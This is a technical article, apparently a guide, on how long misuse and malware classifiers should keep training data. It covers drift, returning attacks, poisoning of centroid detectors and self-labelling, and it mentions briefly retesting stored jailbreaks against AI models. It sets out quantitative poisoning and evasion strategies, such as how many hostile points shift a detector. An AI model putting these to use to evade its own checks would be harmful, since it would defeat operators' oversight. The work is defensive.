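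Two families, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for most of the performance loss. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common only around month 31. When Chow and colleagues added Dnotua samples from that period to the original training set, performance over the following months improved markedly. The training set still contained all the old examples, so the main problem had been missing examples. Removing the old apps might have helped further, but Chow and colleagues did not train a version without them.

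A new malware family can also change what a feature indicates. The web address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking service, appeared in 39% of benign apps and 37% of malware, so on its own it was almost useless for telling them apart. But it appeared in 89% of Dnotua samples. For the Dnotua samples that the first version of the classifier had missed, the address's average weight was about 60 times higher in the version trained on current apps. On its own, a weight that high would count against a large share of benign apps, so the classifier could use the address safely only together with other features, such as a call that starts a background service, which appeared in 88% of Dnotua samples and 6% of benign apps.

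Old examples stayed useful much longer in some families than in others. Chow and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each family on its early samples plus benign apps, then measured how many of the family's later samples it caught.

| Family | Later samples caught |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

A single cut-off date would treat all five families alike, even though old Revmob samples were still enough to train the classifier and old Kuguo samples were not. Benign apps changed little over the period, which supports giving malicious and benign examples separate windows. The analysis covered only the five largest of 177 families, so its findings may not hold for small ones.

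A detector may also fall behind because new malware contains things it has no feature for, such as a new encryption library. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this feature-space drift and contrast it with data-space drift, in which existing features become more or less common. To separate the two, they retrained an Android malware detector every month from 2015 to 2021 on the latest three months of apps. For one version they selected a new set of 20,000 features each time, and for the other they kept the set selected in early 2015.

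The two versions performed almost equally well, and the one with fixed features was slightly better in later years, even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app at the end. The result was the same for Windows malware from 2017 and 2018. Updating the features did help a system that retrained on its own predicted labels, many of which were wrong.

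An operator can therefore probably keep the same features for years, which makes old and new examples easier to combine. But the operator still has to retrain on current examples, because the version that Chen and colleagues never retrained got steadily worse. Their experiment doesn't show whether the operator must also discard old examples, since both retrained versions used a sliding window.

### Testing old labels and old features

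The operator can check whether old labels are still right by having reviewers relabel a sample under today's policy without seeing the original labels. Attacks and benign inputs need separate samples, because a random sample of 400 inputs from traffic with 1% attacks would contain only about four attacks. The reviewers should also relabel some recent examples for comparison, since people disagree even when the policy stays the same. If they change 12% of 400 old labels and 4% of 400 recent ones, changes in the policy or its interpretation have probably made about 8% of the old labels outdated, give or take 4 percentage points.

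The reviewers should get old and recent examples mixed in random order. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that judgments about abusive language shift between labelling sessions, and its simulations include reviewers who improve as they settle into the task and then get worse as they tire. If the reviewers labelled all the old examples first, the operator could mistake the effects of fatigue for a change in policy.

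Old posts may also refer to events that reviewers no longer remember. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 under one set of guidelines. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the speakers' agreement was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, but only 0.43 for hate expressed through cultural or historical references. When a reviewer changes the label on such a post, the new label may be a mistake, so the reason for the change is worth checking.

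Even if the labels hold up, features may have changed sides. The operator can check this by counting, for each period, how many attacks and how many benign inputs contain the feature, and comparing the odds. For encoded text in the two years above, the odds ratios are

$$\frac{600/400}{180/8{,}820}=73.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50/950}{1{,}800/7{,}200}=0.21.$$

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is evidence of an attack, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against one. The ratio doesn't change if attacks become rarer but each class otherwise looks the same, so if it changes a lot, adjusting the classifier's threshold may not be enough.

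Zheng and colleagues use a related test to find features that remain useful over time. A feature passes if its overall frequency stays close to its frequency in the training data, and if its frequencies in malicious and benign apps differ by at least a set amount in every period. The test doesn't consider which class has the higher frequency, so it can miss a reversal. For example, encoded text occurs in 7.8% of all requests in year 1 and 18.5% in year 2. Its frequencies in attacks and benign requests differ by 58 points in year 1 and by 15 points in the opposite direction in year 2. Encoded text would pass a test that allowed overall frequency to change by up to 11 points and required a difference of at least 10 points between classes. The operator should therefore also record which class has the higher frequency in each period.

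A classifier may rely on unstable features even when stable ones are available. Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps up to 2021. The features that best separated malware from benign apps in training continued to do so, but performance declined because the network relied on less stable ones. When they grouped the training data by date and penalised the network for learning patterns that worked differently in different periods, its average F1 over 2015 rose from 0.859 to 0.928. This makes old data more useful, since differences between periods show which patterns are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues did not consider attackers who know how the detector works, and such attackers may target the stable features.

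Testing 20,000 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would flag about 1,000 that hadn't changed. The operator can check only features that have a large weight and occur often enough to count reliably, and act only if a reversal lasts for more than one period.

Many text classifiers have no list of features to go through. For these, the operator can train a temporary model on recent data only, run it on the old examples, and send reviewers the ones where it confidently disagrees with the stored label. If the reviewers agree with the temporary model, the old label needs correcting. If they confirm that the example is an attack, it is one that a classifier trained on a sliding window would miss.

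## Allowing for attackers who bring old methods back

An old attack example is useless if nobody will ever use that attack again, even if its label is correct and its features are sound. Attackers can see what each retrained version blocks, so the operator's choices partly determine whether they return to an old attack. Game theory offers a simple model of this interaction.

### Retraining as a repeated game

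In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose a side of a coin. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. An attacker with two methods, A and B, plays the same game against a defender who can guard against only one at a time. The defender blocks the attack if the choices match. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, each side chooses A or B with equal probability, and half of the attacks get through.

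If a defender guards only against the method the attacker just used, the attacker can get through every time by alternating between two methods.

The mathematician George Brown suggested a rule, now known as fictitious play, in which each player picks the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. The defender guards against the method used most often, and the attacker uses the method guarded least often. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works on average in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players of matching pennies follow the rule and choose A whenever the totals are tied, the attacker gets through in 11 of the first 20 rounds and uses each method ten times. The averages settle down, but the attacker's choices come in streaks of 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds, so each method disappears for longer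 and longer before returning.

Robinson's theorem assumes that the attacker follows the rule too. An attacker who can predict the defender's next choice does much better. If the defender guards against A whenever the totals are tied, an attacker who starts with B and then alternates wins every round, even though the defender uses the full history. The usual remedy is to add randomness. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, mention smoothed variants, including one that adds random amounts to the totals before choosing. Alternation keeps the two totals within one of each other, so enough noise makes the defender's choice close to a coin toss.

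Convergence can also be very slow. Abernethy and colleagues proved that for every whole number $k \geq 2$ there is a zero-sum game in which the distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 2$, cutting the distance to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. With $k = 4$, which is possible in a game with 20 choices per player, it takes 10,000 times as many, which is too slow to help an operator who retrains weekly.

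*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium, because the game is not zero-sum. Misuse detection isn't zero-sum either, since wrongly blocking a customer hurts the operator without helping the attacker.

A real classifier can guard against methods A and B at once, whereas the defender in matching pennies has to give up guarding against one to guard against the other. This is the biggest difference from the game, and it makes old examples more useful to an operator than to that defender. But attackers can also invent a method C, which no number of old examples would cover.

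### A rotation of four methods

Suppose an attacker has four methods and uses each for six weeks before moving to the next. A full rotation takes 24 weeks, so each method is absent for 18 weeks between uses. The operator trains on a 12-week sliding window, retrains every night and receives labels two weeks after each input arrives. For simplicity, assume the classifier blocks a method whenever the training set contains examples of it and misses the method otherwise.

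The attacker uses method A in weeks 1 to 6. The last examples from those weeks leave the training window at the end of week 20, and A returns in week 25. The classifier misses it until reviewers have labelled the first new examples and the operator has retrained, which takes 15 days. A little over a third of the attacks get through (15 days out of 42), and the same happens with every method in every rotation. If the operator retrained weekly, half would get through.

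With a growing window, the classifier misses each method for 15 days when attackers first use it, then catches it from then on, even when they bring it back later. Over four rotations, or 96 weeks, 9% of attacks get through, compared with 36% with a sliding window.

A longer sliding window would work as well, but only if it is longer than the 18-week absence.

| Length of sliding window | Attacks that get through in each later rotation |
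|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 36% |
| 16 weeks | 36% |
| 17 weeks | 19% |
| 18 weeks | 2% |
| 19 weeks | 0% |

An operator who tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 weeks on this traffic would find no difference and might conclude that window length doesn't matter. The formula that relates window length to the speed of drift doesn't predict the jump either, because the jump depends on how long a method goes unused.

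The attacker in this example is also blocked for most of each six-week period. Suppose instead that the attacker changes method as soon as the classifier learns to detect the current one, after 15 days. With four methods, each is absent for 45 days, so a 12-week window still contains examples of it when it returns. With eight methods, each is absent for 105 days, which is longer than the window, so every attack gets through indefinitely. Against a growing window, the same attacker would run out of working methods after 120 days.

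These results depend on the model being able to fit all the methods together. If the attacker invents a new method after two years, the growing window contains a few days of examples of it and 24 weeks' worth of each old one. A simple model may then fit the new method poorly unless the operator gives the new examples more weight or keeps fewer examples of each old method.

### Going back to an earlier detector

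Instead of keeping old examples, an operator can keep old versions of the detector and return to one when it becomes useful again. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, designed a method for this kind of problem. It combines the predictions of many predictors, called experts, and suits data in which the best expert keeps changing but always comes from the same small group. Each expert has a weight, and a higher weight gives it more influence on the combined prediction. Once the correct answer is known, the method changes the weights in two steps:

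1. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss (a measure of how wrong it was) and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is called the posterior, because in one special case this step is Bayes' rule.
2. Mix the new posterior $p_t$ with the posteriors from earlier rounds to get the weights for the next round:

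$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha \sum_{q<t} c_q\, p_q.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number, and the $c_q$ add up to 1. Round 0 stands for the starting weights, which are equal for all experts.

Without the second step, an expert that does badly for a while takes about as long to recover as it spent doing badly. In Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations, the best expert had an average loss of 0.0075 per round and the others 0.083, with $\eta = 2$. After 200 rounds at the higher loss, a former best expert's weight has fallen by a factor of about $10^{13}$ relative to the current best expert's.

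Plain discounting solves this by making old losses count for less, but it also makes old successes count for less. An expert that was excellent a year ago ends up level with experts that were never any good. Discounting training examples by age causes a similar problem. With a half-life of four weeks, an 18-week-old example gets 4% of the weight of a new one, regardless of whether the attack is likely to return. Another approach, from before 2002, mixes in a little of the equal starting weights at each round. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) compares this to a weak restart. This approach also favours no expert over any other.

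Mixing in past posteriors leaves each former leader with a weight that reflects how long it led. In one simulation with 20,000 experts, three took turns being best for 200 rounds each. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, an expert returning for the first time needs about 100 rounds to overtake the current leader if the method mixes in the starting weights, and about 40 if it mixes in the average of all past posteriors.

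In another simulation, which resembled the rotation of attack methods, ten experts took turns of 200 rounds each for three cycles. Mixing in the starting weights did slightly better during the first cycle, when every expert was new, but mixing in past posteriors had clearly lower losses in the later cycles. The best theoretical guarantee requires weighting recent posteriors more heavily, with $c_q$ proportional to $1/(t-q)$, but a simple average did about as well in the simulations and requires storing only two sets of weights.

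The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one an attacker chooses, which is not true of most results in the theory of drift. But it limits losses only relative to the best sequence of experts, so it doesn't help against an attack that none of them recognises. Label delay is a more practical problem, because the weights change only when labels arrive. With a two-week delay, a returning attack could get through for about two weeks. The operator could instead block any input that at least one saved version flags. That would catch the attack at once, but false positives could add up. Ten versions with a false positive rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 1% of benign inputs.

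An operator who saves old versions also has to decide whether to keep training them. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) distinguishes between experts that learn from all the data and experts that learn only from the periods in which they are in use. The second option, freezing, seems better for returning attacks, because saved versions that all trained on all new traffic with a sliding window would become copies of the current detector.

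*Approaches to Adversarial Drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) divides the work by type of attack instead of by period. According to Baqazi's course slides on the paper, it proposes training a separate classifier for each malware family and combining the outputs. A sudden campaign by one family then can't distort what the system has learned about the others. This should also help with returning attacks, since the operator can leave a family's classifier alone while the family is inactive.

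They also proposed what they called responsiveness, which means the system should always correctly classify the important examples whose labels it already has. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a model that fits every training example may do worse on new ones. They therefore added a blocklist and an allowlist around the learned model. A blocklist of old attacks takes little space and needs no retraining, so even an operator with a short sliding window can keep one for years. However, it stops only exact or nearly exact copies.

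Such a list would be useful even when retraining improves the detector overall. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) examined detectors that operators update step by step instead of retraining from scratch. Updated detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware that their previous versions had caught, even when the update method was designed to prevent forgetting. An attacker who kept a few hundred blocked samples and resubmitted them after each update could expect some to pass.

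### How often attacks return

There is fairly good evidence that attackers reuse old methods, but much less on how often a method returns after a long absence. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) grouped Android apps by how often their code called each system function, treating apps with nearly identical call patterns as having the same behaviour. For each quarter from 2013 to 2019, they counted how many apps behaved like apps from earlier quarters. Malware often repeated known behaviour, while benign apps tended to be more novel.

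The share of new behaviour among malware rose and fell. In early 2015, for example, many malicious apps behaved in ways not seen before, and in the following quarters the share of known behaviour rose. Molina-Coronado and colleagues attribute this to a common pattern of infection in which a new technique appears, other malware developers copy it until detectors catch up, and then somebody develops another or varies the old one.

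This supports keeping old malware examples, but not necessarily for long. A behaviour counts as known if it appeared in any earlier quarter, including the one just before, so malware that circulated continuously counts the same as malware that returned after three years. A six-month sliding window might therefore contain most of the known behaviours. Molina-Coronado and colleagues warn that some malware fades away and resurfaces, so a sliding window can discard behaviours that later return. In their own tests, however, detectors trained on only the latest 1,000 apps did almost as well as those trained on everything.

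Their labelling of apps may also make malware look more repetitive than it is. They counted an app as malware only if at least seven antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign only if none did, and they left out the rest. Scanners are better at recognising familiar malware, so some of the most original malware was probably left out or labelled benign.

The novelty of benign apps is compatible with Sethi and Kantardzic's claim that adversarial drift comes only from the malicious class, because that claim only defines which changes count as adversarial. It is harder to reconcile with Chow and colleagues' finding that benign Android apps changed little between 2014 and 2018. The findings probably differ because Chow and colleagues looked at the class as a whole. Each new app can differ from every earlier app even if the share of apps that use a given permission or function stays the same.

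A classifier may wrongly flag software unlike anything in its training set, so new benign behaviour is a reason to keep collecting benign examples. It isn't in itself a reason to delete old ones. Molina-Coronado and colleagues point out that malware is repetitive, which can lead a detector trained on all the data to neglect rarer or newer kinds. An operator who keeps everything may therefore need to remove some near-duplicates.

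More recent work on malware mostly assumes that attacks return. *SEED* (2026) cites earlier research to say that malware families and feature patterns often persist, evolve and reappear, and gives this as a reason to preserve what a detector has learned about old malware. In one analysis, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) groups samples from six large Windows families by campaign, a period when a family was active, instead of by fixed-length window. This suits families that come and go, but the purpose was to detect changes within a family, not to count how often one returned.

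An operator can get a more relevant figure from its own records by sorting confirmed attacks by method, listing the weeks each method appeared, and counting the gaps longer than the proposed window. The records should include blocked attempts, because these show that attackers are still trying the method. The count will be too low if attackers quietly test a method with one or two requests and give up when it fails. Like the measured speed of drift, the count may rise once the operator shortens the window.

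### Methods that no longer work

Some attacks disappear because the weakness they relied on is gone. *Trident* notes that defenders patch software as well as update detectors, and that attackers respond by finding new exploits or modifying existing ones. If a patch makes an exploit harmless on every device, attackers gain nothing by returning to it, even if the detector no longer recognises it. The same is true of a jailbreak that the AI model itself has learned to refuse. Deleting examples of these attacks from the training data does little harm, and may help if benign inputs have started to resemble them.

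The operator therefore needs to know whether an attack would succeed if the detector let it through. They can often test this by running stored attacks against the current system in isolation, with the detector switched off. This is easy for jailbreaks, which are text, and harder for payment fraud, where success may depend on what a merchant or a bank employee does.

An old attack that fails when tested on the newest version of a system may still work on other versions, so its examples shouldn't always be deleted from the training set. Many phones never receive the latest patch, and a company may offer several AI models of which only the newest resists a given jailbreak. A later update can also reopen an old weakness, so the operator should store retired attacks outside the training set and retest them whenever the protected system changes. If attackers modify an exploit, the new version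 may share most of its code with the old one, and the old examples can still help the classifier recognise it.

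## Protecting the training data from attackers and from the classifier's own mistakes

Besides genuine examples that are out of date, training data can contain examples that an attacker sent to shift the next version of the classifier, a tactic security researchers call poisoning. A classifier that learns from its own output can do similar damage without an attacker. In both cases, the training window affects how much weight a bad example gets and how long it stays in the data.

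### How far an attacker can move a mean

The clearest results concern a detector much simpler than most misuse classifiers. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies an unsupervised method that intrusion detection systems have used to spot unusual network traffic. The detector computes the mean of its training points and flags any new point further than a fixed radius $r$ from that mean. Whenever it accepts a point, it updates the mean.

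The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that currently lies outside the radius. In the analysis, the attacker knows the current mean and can send new points but can't alter stored ones. The detector rejects points outside the radius, so the attacker does best by sending a point on the edge, in the direction of the malicious input. This moves the mean and the edge slightly toward that input, and the attacker sends the next point to the new edge.

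Suppose the detector starts with $n$ points and keeps everything. The first hostile point moves the mean by $r/(n+1)$, the next by $r/(n+2)$, and so on, because each new point is a smaller part of the total. After $i$ hostile points, the movement in radii is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The inequality holds because each term $1/k$ is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $k-1$ and $k$.

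With a window fixed at $n$ points, a new point has weight $1/n$ however many came before it. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector makes room for each new point by removing an imaginary point at the current mean instead of an actual old point. Each hostile point then moves the mean by $r/n$, so $i$ hostile points move it by $i/n$ radii. The result is the same on average if the detector removes a random old point.

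An attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^D-1)$ points to move the mean $D$ radii in a growing window, and at least $nD$ in the fixed one. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 3$, that is about 19,100 points for the growing window and 3,000 for the fixed one.

An ordinary sliding window drops its oldest point, and Kloft and Laskov say only that their pessimistic conclusion still applies. An attacker can move this window's mean more easily, because the first points to leave are the original benign ones, which lie around the original mean. Replacing one of them with a hostile point moves the mean by $1/n$ of the distance between the two points. That distance is one radius plus the distance the mean has already moved. After $n$ hostile points, the mean has moved about $e-1\approx 1.7$ radii instead of one. The table gives approximate numbers of hostile points for $n = 1{,}000$.

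| Movement of the mean | Growing window | Fixed window, removing the mean | Sliding window, removing the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 radii | 6,400 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

The logarithm helps only if the malicious input is far from normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 harmless web requests from a German research institute and on 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. An attacker needs 180 points to move the mean 0.18 radii against the fixed window of 1,000 points, and 197 against a growing window that starts with 1,000.

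Over such short distances, a growing window's main protection is its size. If a service adds 1,000 points a week, a growing window contains 52,000 after a year, and an attacker needs about 10,300 hostile points to move its mean 0.18 radii. With a four-week window, the attacker needs about 700. A long sliding window provides some of the same protection. Kloft and Laskov suggest one as a compromise, since a detector that keeps all its data adapts poorly to legitimate change.

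### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

The figures above assume that hostile points arrive with no benign ones in between. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a fraction $f$ of the data and that the detector learns from every benign point. Once the mean has moved $D$ radii, a hostile point pushes it $1/n$ further, while a benign point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected movement per point is

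$$\frac{f-(1-f)D}{n},$$

which is positive only while $D$ is below $f/(1-f)$. The expected movement therefore never exceeds $f/(1-f)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker supplies 5% of the data, and 0.25 at 20%. To move the mean three radii, an attacker would have to supply at least 75%.

This limit doesn't depend on $n$. With a growing window, the mean approaches the same limit more slowly because the weight of each new point shrinks as the window grows. Against a patient attacker, the hostile share of the data matters more than the choice of window.

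For the 20 kinds of exploit, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. They simulated the attack for one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Benign points pull the mean back only if the detector still accepts them. As the mean moves, some fall outside the radius, and the detector stops learning from them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the operator reloads a safe earlier state and pauses updates. With a hostile share of 5% and a false positive limit of 0.5%, the bound on movement rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. To measure the rate before any damage occurs, the operator can delay learning from new data, for example by 24 hours.

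### Recovery after an attack

A sliding window is easier to poison than a growing one, but it recovers faster. Suppose each detector starts with 1,000 benign points, then receives 1,000 hostile ones, and after that only benign ones. The table shows how far the mean remains from its original position, in radii.

| Good points since the attack | Growing window | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
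| 500 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

After 1,000 good points, the sliding window contains no poison. The growing window keeps all of it and can only dilute it.

These figures assume that the operator adds good points whether or not the detector accepts them. A detector whose mean has moved 1.7 radii would reject most benign traffic, so if the operator trained only on points it accepted, few good ones would get in and the poison would stay. The operator would then have to reload a safe state or supply good points from elsewhere. The operator also has to train the new version from scratch, because if training continues from the previous version, some of the poison's effect may survive after the hostile examples have left the window.

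### What carries over to classifiers that use labels

Most misuse classifiers learn from labelled examples of both malicious and harmless inputs. This makes poisoning harder, because a hostile input helps the classifier if reviewers correctly label it as malicious. But attackers can also submit harmless inputs, which influence what the classifier treats as normal even when they are labelled correctly. Attackers can sometimes affect the labels too. Many malware classifiers train on labels from shared antivirus services, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can corrupt those labels at the source.

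Dilution partly protects a classifier from hostile examples. In training, one example among 50,000 usually has a fiftieth of the weight of one among 1,000. But a flexible classifier can learn a rule for one small group of inputs almost independently of the rest. If the window contains 30 hostile examples and 10 honest ones of a rare type of request, the hostile examples supply 75% of the evidence about that type, even if the window also contains a million requests of other types. A growing window dilutes them only if it adds honest examples of the same type.

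The exact bounds don't carry over. They hold only if the detector rejects any training point outside its radius, but an ordinary training set has no such limit. They also describe a mean, which every point affects in the same simple way.

Recovery works much as it does for the centroid detector, provided the labels come from a source the poison hasn't affected. An operator also can't rely on a drift detector alone to raise the alarm, because attackers can target drift detectors too, as Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

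### When a classifier labels its own training data

Self-labelling means retraining a classifier on labels that its previous version assigned, which avoids waiting for reviewers. Malware researchers call these labels pseudo-labels, and Piet and colleagues used self-labelling to detect jailbreaks. Usually the classifier assigns a pseudo-label only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes an update in which people label some of the new samples, the detector labels others, and both are added to the existing training set. Because the training window grows, a wrong label from the detector stays in it until somebody removes it.

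Self-labelling works best when traffic changes gradually. *ADAPT* gives an example with two classes of points that slowly rotate. A classifier that never retrains misclassifies most of them by the end. If it retrains on its own labels after each small rotation, it stays accurate because most of those labels are correct. If the whole rotation happened between two updates, the classifier would get most labels wrong and then train on them. An attacker can cause this kind of sudden change by switching methods abruptly.

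*DroidEvolver*, an Android malware detector that updates itself without human labels, is the best-known case of self-labelling going wrong. It pseudo-labels each new app with the joint prediction of five linear models, and retrains any model that has moved too far from the others. Its original test data contained 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, a far higher share of malware than among real Android apps.

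*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the system after correcting for such biases. According to *ADAPT*, the system's performance dropped suddenly and severely because wrong pseudo-labels reinforced the errors that had produced them. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, but it also got worse quickly when it learned only from pseudo-labels.

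The share of malware affects which pseudo-labels are likely to be wrong. The table shows this for a detector that labels every input, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Malicious share of inputs | Errors among "malicious" labels | Errors among "benign" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

When attacks are rare, almost all "benign" labels are correct, but the few wrong ones are attacks that the detector missed. If 1% of examples are malicious and the detector misses a fifth of them, only about 0.2% of the "benign" labels are wrong, but the next version learns to treat those missed attacks as harmless.

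*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) used different rules for the two classes. It added a random sample of the apps that the detector called malware, including some with low confidence, so that changed malware would enter the training data. It also added an equal number of the apps that the detector most confidently called benign. *MORPH* argues that a prediction of malware is probably right because false positives are rare, but that also depends on how common malware is, as the table shows. *ADAPT* criticises *MORPH* for high false positive rates, which one would expect if many of its "malicious" pseudo-labels were wrong.

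*ADAPT* also sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and benign software and adjusts them as the data change. It trains on blends of examples and their labels, which brings the classifier's confidence closer to how often it is right. On five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF malware, it consistently did better than competing methods that learn from unlabelled data.

The most useful part of *ADAPT* for choosing a window is how it assembles its training set. Each month it combines the original human-labelled data with a new selection of pseudo-labels, instead of adding to the previous month's selection. The human labels never expire, but the classifier reassigns the pseudo-labels at every update. Tree-based models such as random forests then start from scratch, while neural networks continue from their previous parameters and so may retain traces of old errors. *LFreeDA* (2025) tries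 to avoid this problem by not training repeatedly on the classifier's own predictions.

An ordinary sliding window works poorly when a detector labels its own training data. Suppose reviewers label weeks 1 to 4 and the detector labels everything after that. By the end of week 8, a four-week window contains no human labels, and each later version learns only from labels that earlier versions assigned. The window also no longer removes the effects of poisoning, because a poisoned version can pass on its errors through the labels it assigns, even after the hostile examples have left the window. A growing window keeps the human labels, but by week 52 they make up only 8% of the data.

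### Limiting and removing bad data

The $f/(1-f)$ bound is a good reason to cap the share of training data that any one source, such as a customer account or an app developer, can supply. In the centroid model, a 5% cap prevents one hostile source from moving the mean by more than about 0.05 radii, but an attacker with ten accounts could still supply 50% of the data and move the mean by up to a full radius. The cap should therefore apply to something expensive to duplicate, such as a paying organisation, and unverified accounts should also have a combined cap. Because a classifier can learn a separate rule for a rare type of input, the operator should check each source's share within each type of input as well as overall.

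The share of training labels that come from the classifier itself (pseudo-labels) also needs a cap. Alam and colleagues in effect set it at half, because each small batch their detector trains on contains equal numbers of true labels and pseudo-labels.

A trusted set of examples gives the operator a minimum share of good data. These examples should come from sources that attackers can't influence, and reviewers should have checked them. In the centroid model, if trusted points make up half of the data at every update, an attacker who supplies the other half can move the mean by at most one radius on average. With 80% trusted data, the limit is a quarter of a radius. Trusted examples should never be dropped because of age, though reviewers still have to correct their labels when the rules change. The operator can hold some of them out of training to test each new version of the classifier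 before release.

To remove known poisoned examples, the operator needs a record of where each input came from and which person or classifier version labelled it. Suppose an operator using a growing window discovers in week 52 that a group of accounts sent poisoned examples in week 20. Removing them by age would mean deleting the first 20 weeks of data. With records of origin, the operator can delete only those accounts' examples, have reviewers check the labels assigned by classifier versions trained on them, and retrain from scratch. If the bad labels came from a labelling service, the operator can discard them and keep the inputs for relabelling.

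Removing data by origin works only for poison the operator has found. A sliding window also removes unnoticed poison, which is a reason to let unreviewed examples expire while keeping reviewed ones.

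## Comparing windows by replaying past data

Operators who have stored old inputs and their labels can test a training window before they rely on it. They pick a past date, train the classifier on the data they had by then, and measure how well it handles the traffic that followed. This replay takes computing time but puts no customers at risk.

### Running a replay

Suppose the weekly detector has two years of stored requests and a label delay of two weeks. The operator wants to compare sliding windows of 4, 12 and 26 weeks with a growing window. The steps are:

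1. Sort the requests by arrival time, and record when each label arrived.
2. Go to a past date, such as the end of week 30. For each window, collect the examples that fall inside it and already had labels on that date.
3. Train one version per window, with the same type of model and the same settings.
4. Test all four versions on the requests of week 31.
5. Move forward one week and repeat until the data run out.

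This gives 74 test weeks and 296 training runs. If that is too many runs, the operator can retrain every fourth week in the replay, as long as all windows follow the same schedule.

The operator should train each classifier on the labels it had at the time, including mistakes that reviewers corrected later. For scoring, it should use the best labels available now, based on the rules in force during the test week. Malware researchers often skip this distinction. Molina-Coronado and colleagues, for example, assumed that the true label of every training app was known at each retraining.

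A replay can also use more labels than the operator could have obtained. When Kan and colleagues retrained Android malware detectors every month on all past apps, they needed 201,490 new labels over four years, or about 4,200 a month. They cite an estimate that an average company could label only 80 files a day by hand, which is about 2,400 a month. A replay for such a company should use labels for only a sample of each month's apps.

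The stored labels may also be biased. If reviewers mostly looked at requests the old detector had flagged, the records contain few of the attacks it missed, and every window will look better than it is. Reviewing a large random sample of unflagged requests helps reduce this bias.

### Keeping the future out of the training data

In *TESSERACT*, Kan and colleagues give three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example. The malicious and benign examples in each test period must come from the same dates. The malicious share of the test data must be close to the share in live traffic.

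Breaking the first rule can make a detector look far better than it is. Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear classifier, had an F1 score of 0.85 when Kan and colleagues split five years of apps at random. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its F1 score averaged 0.50. A random split puts at least one member of almost every malware family into the training set, including families that did not yet exist when the test apps appeared.

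The second rule prevents a classifier from learning dates. If all the benign apps are newer than the malware, it can separate them by checking for recently added Android functions. Kan and colleagues note that mismatched dates in the training data don't bias the test, but can still make the classifier rely on such irrelevant differences. Giving attacks and benign examples separate windows has this drawback. A detector trained on five years of attacks and three months of benign traffic may flag anything old-fashioned. In a replay, the operator would see this as false positives on customers with outdated software.

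The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common attacks are. When trained on 90% malware, Drebin had an F1 of 0.39 if 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 if 90% were. Detection rate and false positive rate don't depend on the share of attacks, since each is calculated from only one class.

Settings can also leak future data into a replay. Features, thresholds and the mix of classes must come from data that the operator had on the replay date. Kan and colleagues tuned the class mix on the last four months of the training year, never on test data. The window length is a setting too, so an operator who replays ten windows and picks the best should expect it to do a little worse in future than in the replay. The operator can check this by keeping the latest few months out of the comparison and testing the chosen window on them at the end.

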